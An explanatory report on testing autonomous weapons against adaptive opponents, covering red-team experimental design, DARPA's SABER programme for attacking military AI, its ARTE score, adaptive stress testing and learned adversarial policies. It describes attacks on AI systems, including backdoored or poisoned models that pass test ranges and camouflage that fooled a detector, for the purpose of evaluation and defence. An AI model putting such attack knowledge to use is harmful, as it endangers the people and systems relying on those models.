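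If a red team defeats all the drones on the first morning of a weapon test, the testers can change the scenario and continue, but they should record the two runs as separate conditions. They should report the first as "defeated by an unrestricted red team" and any later success with the restrictions listed. They should also agree before the test on what would justify a restart, because afterwards it will be hard to tell a flaw in the scenario from an unwelcome result.

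### Eight red teams for one drone

For the drone, testers can set how much each red team knows and how long it has to prepare, then let the team choose its own moves. In the simplest layout, half of the teams get a written description of the drone and half get a captured working drone. Within each half, some teams have two days to prepare and others have two weeks. Testers randomly assign two fresh teams to each of the four combinations. DARPA's SABER programme also varies how much access its red teams have.

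| | Two days to prepare | Two weeks to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | Teams 1 and 2 | Teams 3 and 4 |
| Captured working drone | Teams 5 and 6 | Teams 7 and 8 |

Each team moves trucks past the drone ten times, choosing its own tactics and learning the result after each engagement. That makes 80 engagements, but because each team tends to stick to its own approach, they carry less information than 80 independent ones. Suppose that the correlation between any two results from the same team is 0.3. The usual correction divides the number of engagements by the design effect:

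1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The 80 engagements therefore estimate the drone's overall success rate about as precisely as 22 independent ones would (80/3.7). Adding teams improves the estimate much more than adding engagements with the same teams.

| Teams | Engagements per team | Total engagements | Equivalent independent engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 22 |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 24 |
| 16 | 5 | 80 | 36 |
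| 16 | 10 | 160 | 43 |

However many engagements one team fights, they provide no more information than about 3.3 (1/0.3) independent engagements, because repetition only shows more precisely how that team performs.

The team is therefore the unit of replication. Kass defines an experimental unit as the smallest unit that testers assign to a treatment. Here they give the captured drone to a team, and what the team learns from the drone can affect all ten of the team's engagements. With only one team per cell, the testers could not separate the effect of the captured drone from the skill of the team that received it. The second team in each cell shows how much results vary under the same conditions.

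The Army made a similar mistake in planning the Stryker test. It counted 10,140 potential casualties over 36 missions and calculated a better than 75% chance of distinguishing a casualty rate of 13% from one of 10%. The National Academies panel objected that casualties are not independent, because a battle that starts badly will produce more of them. It suggested using skirmishes as the unit of analysis. That may be reasonable with a scripted enemy, but when the enemy learns, skirmishes on different days can share the same commander's plan, so they may not be independent either. Tests also often include few battles. *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing*, from the National Academies, describes a force-on-force test of the Apache Longbow helicopter that consisted of 30 trials, 15 of them with the older helicopter.

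With eight teams, the drone's testers can detect only very large effects. To estimate the value of a captured drone, they compare the four teams that had one with the four that did not. Suppose the drone succeeds in about 60% of engagements overall. The standard error of the difference would be 11 percentage points if the engagements were independent, but the correlation between them raises it to 21. The testers must also estimate the variation between teams from only four pairs, so a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or 58 points, to each side. They could be confident that the captured drone mattered if the drone's success rate fell from 90% to 30%, but not if it fell from 80% to 40%.

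Forty teams, ten per cell, would narrow the interval to about 19 points on each side. Few programmes could afford this in the field, where, according to McCue, it is hard to complete even five repetitions of most experiments with live opposing forces. Simulated battles such as RAID's are cheaper, but their usefulness depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### Blocks, crossovers and run order

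Blocking can help testers learn more from a small number of teams. Testers group similar teams, then assign conditions at random within each group. For the drone, testers might use four teams of engineers and four of truck drivers, with one team of each kind in every cell. As Urban Warrior showed, engineers bring skills of their own, and blocking keeps testers from mistaking those skills for the value of a captured drone. If the two kinds of team perform alike, blocking slightly widens the confidence interval, because the testers have used some of their data to estimate a difference that doesn't exist.

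In a crossover experiment, each team faces two versions of the drone, half of the teams in one order and half in the other. Each team is compared with itself, so differences in talent largely cancel out. But what a team learns about one version may help it against the other, and may help more in one order than in the other. Suppose the old and new drones each succeed 80% of the time against fresh teams. The new drone's success rate falls to 60% against teams that have already fought the old one, while the old drone's falls only to 75% against teams that have already fought the new one. Averaged over both orders, the old drone succeeds 77.5% of the time and the new one 70%, although they are equally effective against fresh teams.

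Testers can avoid this error by comparing only the first version that each team faced, but they then lose half the data and the advantage of comparing each team with itself. They should still report the 60%. If the enemy has been fighting the old drone for a year, that figure is a better guide to the new drone's performance than its result against fresh teams.

The order of the engagements also lets testers measure learning itself. A simple model for engagement number i of team j is

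Y_ij = c + t_j + b(i − 1) + ε_ij

where Y_ij is 1 if the drone succeeds and 0 if it fails, c is the average first-engagement success rate for the team's cell, t_j is the team's departure from that average, b is the change in success from one engagement to the next, and ε_ij is chance variation. If the drone begins at 80% and b is −4 percentage points, its success falls to 44% by the tenth engagement. The average over all ten is 62%, which describes neither the drone's first week nor its later ones.

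To estimate b, testers fit a line to each team's ten results and average the eight slopes. Each slope comes from a single team's results, so differences in the teams' starting skill do not affect it. Under the same assumptions as before, and if all teams learn at the same rate, the 95% interval is about ±4 points around the estimate. A true decline of 4 points per engagement would therefore be at the edge of what the test could detect. If some teams learn faster than others, the interval is wider.

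A straight line also describes a team's learning only roughly. A team may struggle for six engagements and then discover that decoys work, and the drone's success drops at once. Testers should plot each team's results separately and record its choice of tactics, because eight sudden drops on different days can look like steady learning when averaged.

When the drone's success rate changes over a series of flights, the order of the flights alone doesn't show why. The red team may have learned, but the drone's crew may also have improved, its batteries may have worn out, or the weather may have changed. Testers can check by mixing in flights against a scripted convoy that always behaves the same way and keeping those results separate. If the drone's success rate stays at 80% against the script but falls from 80% to 44% against the free-playing red team, the red team's learning is the likely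 cause. If it falls against both, something else caused part of the decline.

Testers can also use free play and controlled trials in separate stages. The Stryker panel recommended splitting operational tests into a first stage for learning where a system does well or badly and a second for confirming its performance. For the drone, teams could play freely in the first stage to find tactics that defeat it. In the second, testers would randomly assign the most effective of those tactics to other crews and measure the drone's success against each tactic.

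## Red teams that attack autonomous systems in field exercises

The red teams in the previous section defended buildings, hid fighters and moved trucks. An enemy can also attack an autonomous weapon's software, sensors or training data, which takes different skills. Military testers have practised such attacks on ordinary computer systems for years, and DARPA's SABER programme is adapting their methods to self-driving vehicles and drones.

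### From cooperative search to adversarial assessment

Cyber testers usually start with a cooperative stage, in which the developers explain the system and the testers look for as many weaknesses as they can. In an adversarial assessment, the testers play an enemy who has to break into the system without the developers' help and then disrupt the mission.

Suppose the developers of the truck-hunting drone tell its testers that anyone who gets a maintenance laptop could replace the drone's recognition software, a weakness the testers might never have found alone. A second team, without the developers' help, then has a week to reach the laptop without alerting the soldiers who guard it. If the team fails, the weakness remains, but the army knows that an enemy with similar skill and time would struggle to use it. If the team succeeds, the army also learns how long the soldiers took to notice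 and how many missions the drone lost.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) reproduces the six phases of cyber testing from a 2020 Pentagon guidebook. Testers identify the security requirements and map where an attacker could get in. They then search for weaknesses cooperatively and attack the system while it is still in development. Before fielding, they repeat the cooperative and adversarial assessments. Nathaniel Bastian, the army lieutenant colonel who runs SABER, compared the state of AI testing with this sequence and found rough counterparts for the first three phases but none for the other three.

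The Pentagon has since moved away from the fixed sequence. DAU, the university that trains its acquisition staff, announced that a revised policy would retire the six phases and their names. The Pentagon manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (Department of War, 2026), in force since February 25, 2026, instead calls for cooperative and adversarial tactics throughout a system's life. Testers attack the system, developers fix the weaknesses this exposes, and testers attack again. The testers must be independent of the developers and use current threat intelligence.

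The manual also allows both approaches in one event, often called purple teaming because it combines an attacking red team with a defending blue team. The manual requires adversarial work to be "collaborative" to make the best use of short test periods, but a red team that coordinates its attacks with the defenders learns little about whether an enemy could surprise them. The manual covers only developmental testing and does not replace operational tests.

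### Who does what in SABER

Researchers have fooled AI models many times, mostly in laboratories. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which invited companies to bid, points out that these researchers often had full access to the model and perfect control over its inputs. Their results therefore give an upper bound on what an attack can do. For example, a printed pattern that misleads a camera indoors may fail outside because of glare, rain or the angle of view.

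The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. But it warned that an attacker can develop a deception on one model and use it against another he can't access, and that some attacks need no access at all.

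SABER divides the work among three groups. Contractors develop attack techniques, and one of them combines these into a toolkit. Research teams that already work with the Pentagon provide the vehicles and drones and act as the blue team. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects.

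According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the programme's main score applies to the whole red team, including the government's part. The government team therefore helps to judge its own work and has some reason to prefer attacks and measurements that raise the score. A separate group of evaluators would reduce the risk of bias.

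The red team has to break in for itself. DARPA ruled out giving it passwords, pre-installed back doors or the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) before an attack. However, the team does receive general information about its target, and DARPA later told bidders that the exercises would try four levels of access:

- white-box, with full knowledge of the model;
- gray-box, with partial knowledge;
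- black-box, with only the model's inputs and outputs;
- hidden-box, without even those.

White-box access is hard to reconcile with the ban on handing over weights, unless the team has to steal the weights first or DARPA relaxes the ban for some runs.

In SABER, the red team must attack through the AI. It may use a network intrusion to alter the model that steers a vehicle, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the programme focused on weaknesses that ordinary cyber tests miss. An enemy would use whichever route was easier, however, so a vehicle that did well in SABER could still be vulnerable to ordinary cyberattacks. The National Academies report notes that conventional threats, such as software flaws and insiders, often outweigh the newer AI-specific ones.

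### Two exercises of nine months

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drones |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed on the way to its goal | Reduce the share of missions, such as reconnaissance or strike, that the drones complete |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Optical, thermal |
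| Months of the programme | 5–13 | 14–22 |

Each exercise includes four week-long events, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1, the red team uses only existing techniques, which gives a baseline. It then adds the contractors' new tools. DARPA expects the red team's score to rise above the baseline by 10% in month 3, 20% in month 6 and 40% in month 9.

According to Bastian, the hypothesis behind this plan is that a red team with the latest techniques and tools can assess AI systems more effectively than a team without them. Comparing results from months 1 and 9 is a weak test of that hypothesis because, as in the Stryker test, experience could account for part of the improvement. DARPA could isolate the effect of the tools by adding a second team in month 9 with the same experience but only the old tools.

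Bastian describes the choice of the two systems as a designed-experiment approach because they cover different conditions. The ground vehicle moves along predictable paths and carries its own lights, while the drone can approach from any direction and depends on ambient light. Testing both can show whether an attack technique works on more than one machine. But the systems differ in all these respects at once, so if an attack stops the vehicle and not the drone, testers cannot tell from the comparison which difference was responsible.

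Only the red team is supposed to adapt. DARPA said it would learn from each assessment, with no "back-and-forth" with the blue team. The red team will share its findings, but making the vehicles and drones more robust is outside the programme's scope. This suits a programme for building a red team, but is less helpful to an army that wants to know how long a weapon will stay useful, since that also depends on how quickly its engineers respond.

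The contracts followed in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February, and BidPulsar, a contract-tracking site, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin. On May 4, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. These announcements describe planned work and contain no exercise results.

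According to HigherGov (2026), another contract tracker, BAE's contract runs from February 1, 2026, to January 31, 2028. If the programme's 24 months match those dates, the ground vehicle events would fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. The drone events would follow between March and November 2027.

### Reading the ARTE score

SABER's main measure is AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

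ARTE = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1. A higher score means a more effective red team.

Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h undisturbed and 12 km/h under attack, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5 and C is 0.4, equal weights give 1/[(0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3] = 1/0.5 = 2.0. The table compares this baseline with three hypothetical later attacks.

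| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE with equal weights | ARTE with 80% of the weight on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| More damaging | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.73 | 2.56 |
| Faster and cheaper | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.89 |
| Useless but almost free | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.73 | 1.23 |

With equal weights, all three later attacks score 36% above the baseline, well past the month 6 target and just short of the month 9 target. The more damaging attack slows the vehicle to 8 km/h. Under the faster and cheaper attack, the vehicle still travels at 12 km/h, as before. The last attack doesn't slow it at all. Evaluators would presumably discard that last result, but the formula has no rule that excludes it.

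With 80% of the weight on P, the more damaging attack scores 46% above the baseline, the faster and cheaper one only 8% above it, and the useless one well below it. DARPA left the weights open so that they could reflect the setting of each exercise, and they may differ between the vehicle and the drones. The scaling of time and cost will also depend on each exercise's own baseline. An ARTE of 2.5 against the vehicle therefore can't be compared with an ARTE of 2.5 against the drones.

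Time and cost belong in an assessment because an attack that takes a laboratory six months is less of a threat than one a driver can improvise. DARPA wants the metric to show a range of workable trade-offs instead of one best attack, but readers can see those trade-offs only if the evaluators publish P, T, C and the weights along with the score. Someone deciding whether to field the vehicle should look at P first.

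The cost figure may also overstate how expensive a technique would be for an enemy who uses it repeatedly. DARPA told bidders that their research and development costs would affect the score, but an enemy pays most of those costs once and can then use the technique against every drone of the same design.

Bastian treats the inverse of the score, 1/ARTE, as a proxy for operational security risk. A better attack lowers the inverse, so a low value would have to mean high risk. In the example, the inverse falls from 0.50 to 0.37 whether the attack becomes more damaging or just cheaper, so a change in it is poor evidence that the vehicle itself has become more or less vulnerable.

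### The Marines and the detector

Some of the most effective attacks take little time or money. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, describes one in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA engineers trained an AI system to detect approaching people by having a group of Marines walk around it for several days. The engineers then challenged the Marines to reach the system undetected. Some somersaulted towards it, others crept up under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of them.

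Scharre's account is second-hand, from a DARPA official. It describes an early system on one occasion, so it isn't evidence of how well current detectors work. It illustrates how people can find a weakness that a test planner would be unlikely to list as a factor. The system had learned from examples of people walking. The Marines had spent days providing those examples, and they chose to move differently or look like something else.

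The Marines needed no access to the software. The National Academies report recommends research both on opponents like them, who rely on camouflage and concealment and leave the network alone, and on opponents who break in. The Marines' methods would score very high on ARTE, and they should. If P were 0 and both T and C were 0.05, the score with equal weights would be 30.

### What field exercises add and what they miss

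A field exercise tests the whole system, including its real sensors. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian criticized earlier work for focusing too much on the model. An attacker can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the training data and the links between components. Testing the parts separately would not show whether another component will correct a fault, as when radar corrects a camera's mistake, or whether the fault will lead to a missed target.

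Field exercises can also include the people who supervise the machine. DARPA plans to account for how attacks affect a human supervisor's decisions. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that researchers did not understand this effect well. An operator might notice that a drone is ignoring obvious trucks and call it back, or might trust it and send another.

The main statistical limit is that few trials fit into a week. Suppose the drones complete 18 of 20 missions undisturbed and 11 of 20 under attack. P is 0.61, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.93. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and equal weights, the ARTE score could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3. That range is wide enough to hide the expected improvement from 2.0 to 2.2 by month 3. The true range is probably wider, because one team plans all the attacks.

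Safety rules also affect the results. No range would let an armed drone dive on a truck with a driver inside, so testers use empty trucks, dummy warheads or a simulated strike. They may also have to limit jamming that could disrupt aircraft or telephones nearby. The enemy has no such limits, and an exercise without jamming does not show whether a drone can withstand it.

A red team's results also depend on its members. According to Bastian, no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying, accrediting and employing AI red teams. Using several teams would help to show whether a drone withstood an attack because it was robust or because the red team was weak, but SABER is building a single model team. A later section covers a further problem with keeping the same team for every exercise.

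Even an excellent red team can miss an attack that an enemy prepared long before. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. DARPA mentions a related possibility, a poisoned model that fails in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. The National Academies committee considered it intractable to test for every possible trigger. It recommended making the model fail through a simulated backdoor and checking whether a separate monitor detects the failure. Testers can measure this, but a monitor that detects the simulated failure might not detect one caused by an enemy's backdoor.

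The committee also wanted red teams to work closely with other testers, who can check systems against the threats that red teams uncover. Developers can train a model to resist those attacks, but the committee found that such defences don't work against new ones and that performance often falls as robustness improves. So after a repair, testers need to repeat the attack and also fly the drone against ordinary trucks again.

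Secrecy makes these exercises harder for outsiders to check. SABER's participants need at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve publications in advance. These restrictions are reasonable because a detailed report would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. But secrecy also limits the red team, which can't use techniques classified above Secret. If the Pentagon knows of a better attack that is classified higher, the drone can pass the exercise without facing it.

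## How worst-case search differs from a strategic opponent

A week-long field exercise has room for a few dozen trials, while a simulator can run thousands overnight. Testers can therefore use worst-case search, in which an algorithm looks for conditions that make a system fail. Researchers often call the part of the algorithm that chooses these conditions an "adversary", as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) do in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The name is misleading for weapons testers, because the algorithm can do things no enemy can and may also fail to test an enemy's best moves.

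Corso and colleagues describe three tasks for such algorithms. Falsification looks for any disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or another vehicle's sudden turn, that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure most likely to occur by chance. The third task is to estimate how often any failure would occur by chance. In all three, the algorithm treats the system as a black box, so it only needs to run the system and observe the result.

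### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing is a method for the second task. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set it up as a loop between a simulator and a search agent, which is the part of the program that chooses disturbances:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft on converging courses.
2. At each time step t, the agent picks a disturbance x_t. The simulator works out how the system reacts and moves to the next state.
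3. The agent receives a reward of log p(x_t | s_t), where p is the probability of that disturbance in the current state s_t. The less likely the disturbance, the lower the reward.
4. When the run ends, the agent receives a fixed bonus if the system failed. Otherwise it receives a penalty for how far the run was from a failure, such as the closest distance between the two aircraft.
5. The agent starts again and uses the rewards from earlier runs to choose better disturbances.

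The objective is to

maximize Σ log p(x_t | s_t), subject to the run ending in a failure.

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Without the probabilities, it would often return useless answers. As Lee and colleagues point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no autopilot could prevent that crash.

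The bonus must be large enough for the agent to prioritize failure over likelihood. The penalty helps the agent learn from unsuccessful runs because it reflects how close each run came to a failure. The method does not account for how severe a failure is, so the "worst case" it returns may be fairly mild.

### The ACAS X results

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, and the researchers could not read its internal state, so they had the agent choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run,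 so the agent could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

The agent found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Ordinary random simulation, given the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, found none.

The two-aircraft encounters were drawn from situations likely to lead to a near collision, and the agent then chose how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory, so the results are not accident rates. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. One aircraft then began its climb from below the other, and they nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. Several other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre against the advisory before obeying it. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all the aircraft received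 conflicting messages and flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of that problem and were working on it.

The researchers also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and for the reverse. From 2,700 starting situations in each search, they found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. This agrees with conventional simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54%. Weapons testers could use the same comparison to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

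In 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

### Newer searches

Adaptive stress testing also tends to find failures that no system could have avoided and to find the same types repeatedly, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly criticizes falsification in general for tending to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored.

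Recent work therefore tries to describe the whole range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a generative model trained on a scenario in which a car crosses an intersection in front of another vehicle. Given any starting position, the model produces many sequences of sensor errors that end in a collision. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026) that a bookseller listed for release on November 10, brings these methods together. It covers falsification, failure probabilities, and formal methods that calculate which states a system can reach. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, demonstrated some of the book's algorithms on aircraft collision avoidance.

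One new method behaves more like a strategic opponent. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an agent to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. The agent observes only part of the simulation and chooses each ship's next waypoint based on what it has observed so far. But its reward discourages abrupt changes of course, to keep the traffic realistic, whereas a hostile captain would turn abruptly if that helped him.

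### One drone, two methods

Suppose a drone has to find and hit an ammunition depot. Near the end of its flight, it turns to attack from the east or the west, depending on the wind. It attacks from the east 60% of the time. In 5% of flights its camera freezes, and it misses. The defenders can lay a smoke screen on one side of the depot, but must light it before the drone turns. If the smoke is on the side the drone attacks from, the drone misses.

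To use adaptive stress testing, testers need a probability for each disturbance, including the smoke. Records from other sites show smoke on the east side in 2% of attacks, on the west side in 1%, and none in the rest. The two likeliest kinds of failure, both with the drone coming from the east, then score as follows:

- frozen camera, no smoke: log 0.6 + log 0.97 + log 0.05 = −3.54
- working camera, smoke on the east side: log 0.6 + log 0.02 + log 0.95 = −4.47

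The search returns the frozen camera. Given those records, this is correct, and the overall probability of failure is only 6.5%.

The depot's commander would choose the smoke because he wants to save his ammunition. He considers the fuel, time and risk a move involves, but it makes no difference to him that other commanders rarely used smoke. Testers can partly correct for this by keeping the probabilities for the wind and the camera and removing them for anything the enemy controls. The smoke then scores −0.56 and the frozen camera −3.51, so the search returns the smoke.

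A strategic opponent may also want something other than the failure the testers defined. He might let the drone hit an empty shed, or save his smoke for a larger attack the next day. A search that counts only misses on the depot would not reproduce either decision.

The commander also has less information than the search. The search can replay the same flight with the same wind, so it can place the smoke based on which way the drone will turn. The commander has to decide from what his lookouts have seen so far, and even if he knew the drone's software completely, he would not know which way the wind will blow. He may also know little about the software. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of attacks on industrial and other control systems, notes that researchers commonly assume an attacker who knows the system completely. It calls this a useful worst-case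 benchmark, although real attackers' knowledge ranges from none to partial.

Finally, the commander responds to what the drone does. Adaptive stress testing returns one sequence of disturbances, which may stop working if the drone turns a second earlier. The commander can adjust because he has a policy, a rule for choosing his next action based on what he has observed. Some searches also learn policies, as the one for ships does, but an intelligent adversary can adapt over a much longer period. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) warns that such an adversary may wait a long time, learn how the system works, and collude with others before attacking.

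### Why a complete search sets an upper limit

The search has information that a strategic opponent lacks, which makes its result useful as a limit. Let a be the defenders' moves and w be all the chance events in one attack, including the wind, the camera and any random choices by the drone. D(a, w) is 1 if the drone misses and 0 if it hits, after the simulator has accounted for the drone's reactions.

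A commander with policy π will make some set of moves a_π(w) when the chance events are w. A search that knows w in advance could choose those same moves or better ones. For every w, therefore,

D(a_π(w), w) ≤ max_a D(a, w)

Averaging both sides over the chance events shows that the commander cannot defeat the drone more often than the search does. A script is also a policy, one that ignores whatever its followers see during the attack. The best adaptive opponent therefore does at least as well as the best script:

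best script ≤ best adaptive opponent ≤ search that knows the chance events

For the depot, the figures are:

| Who places the smoke | What they know when they light it | Drone misses |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always says west | Nothing | 43% |
| Commander who always chooses east | Where past attacks came from | 62% |
| Commander with lookouts who are right 80% of the time | The drone's path so far | 81% |
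| Search | Which way the drone will turn | 100% |

Each figure is the 5% of flights with a frozen camera plus the share of the other 95% in which the smoke is on the correct side. With the lookouts, for example, the figure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.81.

The order compares the best script with the best opponent, and an unskilled red team may do worse than a well-written script. A tester who knew the usual winds could have scripted "always east" and matched the first commander's 62%. The commander with lookouts gains 19 points by reacting to each attack. Foresight adds another 19 points, which no real enemy could gain.

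Adaptive stress testing goes further because it chooses the chance events as well as knowing them. It could freeze the camera on every run, so if a weapon sometimes fails by chance, testers learn almost nothing from the search finding a failure. To get a useful limit on how often an enemy could stop the drone, testers should draw the wind and camera faults at random, let the search see them, and let it choose only the enemy's moves. If the drone still gets through in 90% of runs, no enemy limited to those moves can hold it below 90%. If the search stops the drone every time, the test sets no limit, and testers need a more realistic opponent to find out how much of the search's success depends on foresight. Opponents trained by machine learning, covered in the next section, can fill that role.

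The limit also holds only if the drone stays the same. If its designers respond to the lookouts by varying its route, each side's best choice depends on the other's. A later section on minimax test plans covers this problem.

In practice, a search is rarely complete. If it stops after 2,000 runs, it may miss the combination that defeats the drone, and its figure could then be lower than a good commander's. Testers also can't skip the search and run only the scenario that looks hardest to them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that this shortcut assumes a system that passes a critical test will also pass easier ones. That assumption generally doesn't hold for self-driving cars, and none of the eight autopilots in the paper's experiments was consistent enough to meet it.

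### The missing decoy

Suppose the engineers give the drone a thermal camera that sees through the smoke but freezes as often as the old one. They search every combination of wind, camera faults and smoke. The drone now misses in 5% of runs, and the engineers report that no enemy can make it miss more often.

The defenders then build a false depot and heat it. The drone attacks this decoy in 70% of the flights in which its camera works, so it misses the real depot in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 71.5% of attacks, compared with a supposed upper limit of 5%. The engineers had calculated correctly, but the inequality holds only if the search can make every move that the enemy can, and they had not included decoys.

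Once the engineers add decoys to the search, its figure also rises to 71.5%. But someone has to think of decoys first, and an algorithm that combines listed moves cannot do that. Human red teams are better at inventing new moves, as the Marines showed when they somersaulted past a detector. Testers can let a red team play freely, add its successful tricks to the simulator, and then search for the most damaging combinations.

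### Accidents and defeats

The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers recommends automated searches for outliers and boundaries to map where a system works safely and effectively, and separately recommends adversarial testing to reveal an enemy's likely tactics. But the only technical paper it recommends on adversarial testing is about generating tests for autonomous vehicles in simulation, which makes the two approaches easy to confuse.

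For the depot, confusing them would lead the army to pay for the wrong repair. It can afford either a camera that never freezes or the thermal camera:

| Repair | Misses if smoke is as rare as in past records | Misses against a commander with smoke and lookouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 81% |
| Camera that never freezes | 1.6% | 80% |
| Thermal camera | 5% | 5% |

Adaptive stress testing, with probabilities from past records, points to the frozen camera. Repairing that would prevent three-quarters of the failures in the first column but barely affect the second. The first column shows how often the drone will fail by accident, when nobody changes his behaviour to stop it. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide to this rate because wind and faulty cameras do not react to the drone. The second column shows how often this enemy can stop the drone with the moves he has. To estimate that,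 testers need an opponent who chooses his moves for their effect, and they need to revise the estimate when the enemy builds a decoy.

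## Opponents trained by machine learning

The commander in the depot example has only his lookouts' reports and can't look ahead as the search does. To estimate how well anyone could do with those reports, testers can train a program against the drone in a simulator until the program is good at stopping it. Such a program is a learned adversary, an opponent whose policy comes from machine learning.

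The procedure has four steps:

1. Testers freeze the drone's software. The drone still reacts during each attack, but it doesn't change from one attack to the next.
2. They decide what the opponent can observe and do, and what earns it a reward. Here it sees the lookouts' report, chooses a side for the smoke and earns a point if the drone misses.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs thousands of simulated attacks. The opponent starts with random choices, and the algorithm gradually makes the choices that earned points more likely.
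4. Testers switch off the learning and measure the drone's success in new attacks.

At first, the opponent picks a side at random, and the drone misses in 52.5% of attacks. With enough practice, the opponent learns to follow the lookouts, and the drone misses in 81%.

Freezing the drone's model makes its reactions part of the opponent's environment, like the wind, so algorithms designed for a single learner can train the opponent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Policies* that a frozen target is also realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

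Training also requires a suitable simulator. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the US Army Research Laboratory's attempt to train an artificial commander. The researchers needed a simulator that ran faster than real time, handled many battles in parallel, varied conditions at random, and represented terrain, visibility and weapon ranges realistically. They found none that did all of this, so they adapted the video game *StarCraft II* and a military simulator called OpSim.

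### What a trained opponent proves

A best response is the policy that does best against one given, fixed opponent. Training is an attempt to find the best response to the frozen drone. Let V(π, μ) be the drone's success rate when it follows policy π and its opponent follows policy μ. The drone's worst case is the lowest success rate that any opponent can force on it, so for any trained opponent μ̂,

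min_μ V(π, μ) ≤ V(π, μ̂)

If an opponent makes the drone miss in 81% of attacks, the drone's worst-case success rate is therefore at most 19%, give or take about two points if testers measured it over 1,000 attacks. This holds however crude the learning algorithm was, provided that real defenders have the same lookouts and smoke and that the simulator is accurate. If training had stopped once the opponent had learned to put smoke on the east side every time, the limit would have been 38%, which would also have been correct but less informative.

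Researchers often express the same idea as exploitability, which is how much worse a system does when its opponent plays a best response instead of an equilibrium policy. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. A trained opponent gives a lower limit on exploitability, because a better opponent might gain more.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, call such an opponent an approximate best response. Their method combines a neural network with a search of possible continuations, and uses the frozen player's own policy to predict its replies. In two games small enough to calculate the true best response, the method found 86% to nearly 100% of the exploitability.

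The trained opponent did worse in a larger poker game. Against a player who always calls, it found only 69% of the known exploitability, while an older method with a built-in poker rule found 99%. In chess, it learned to beat an early version of a program but failed against later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. But the chess program was far from perfect, since it couldn't beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, another chess program.

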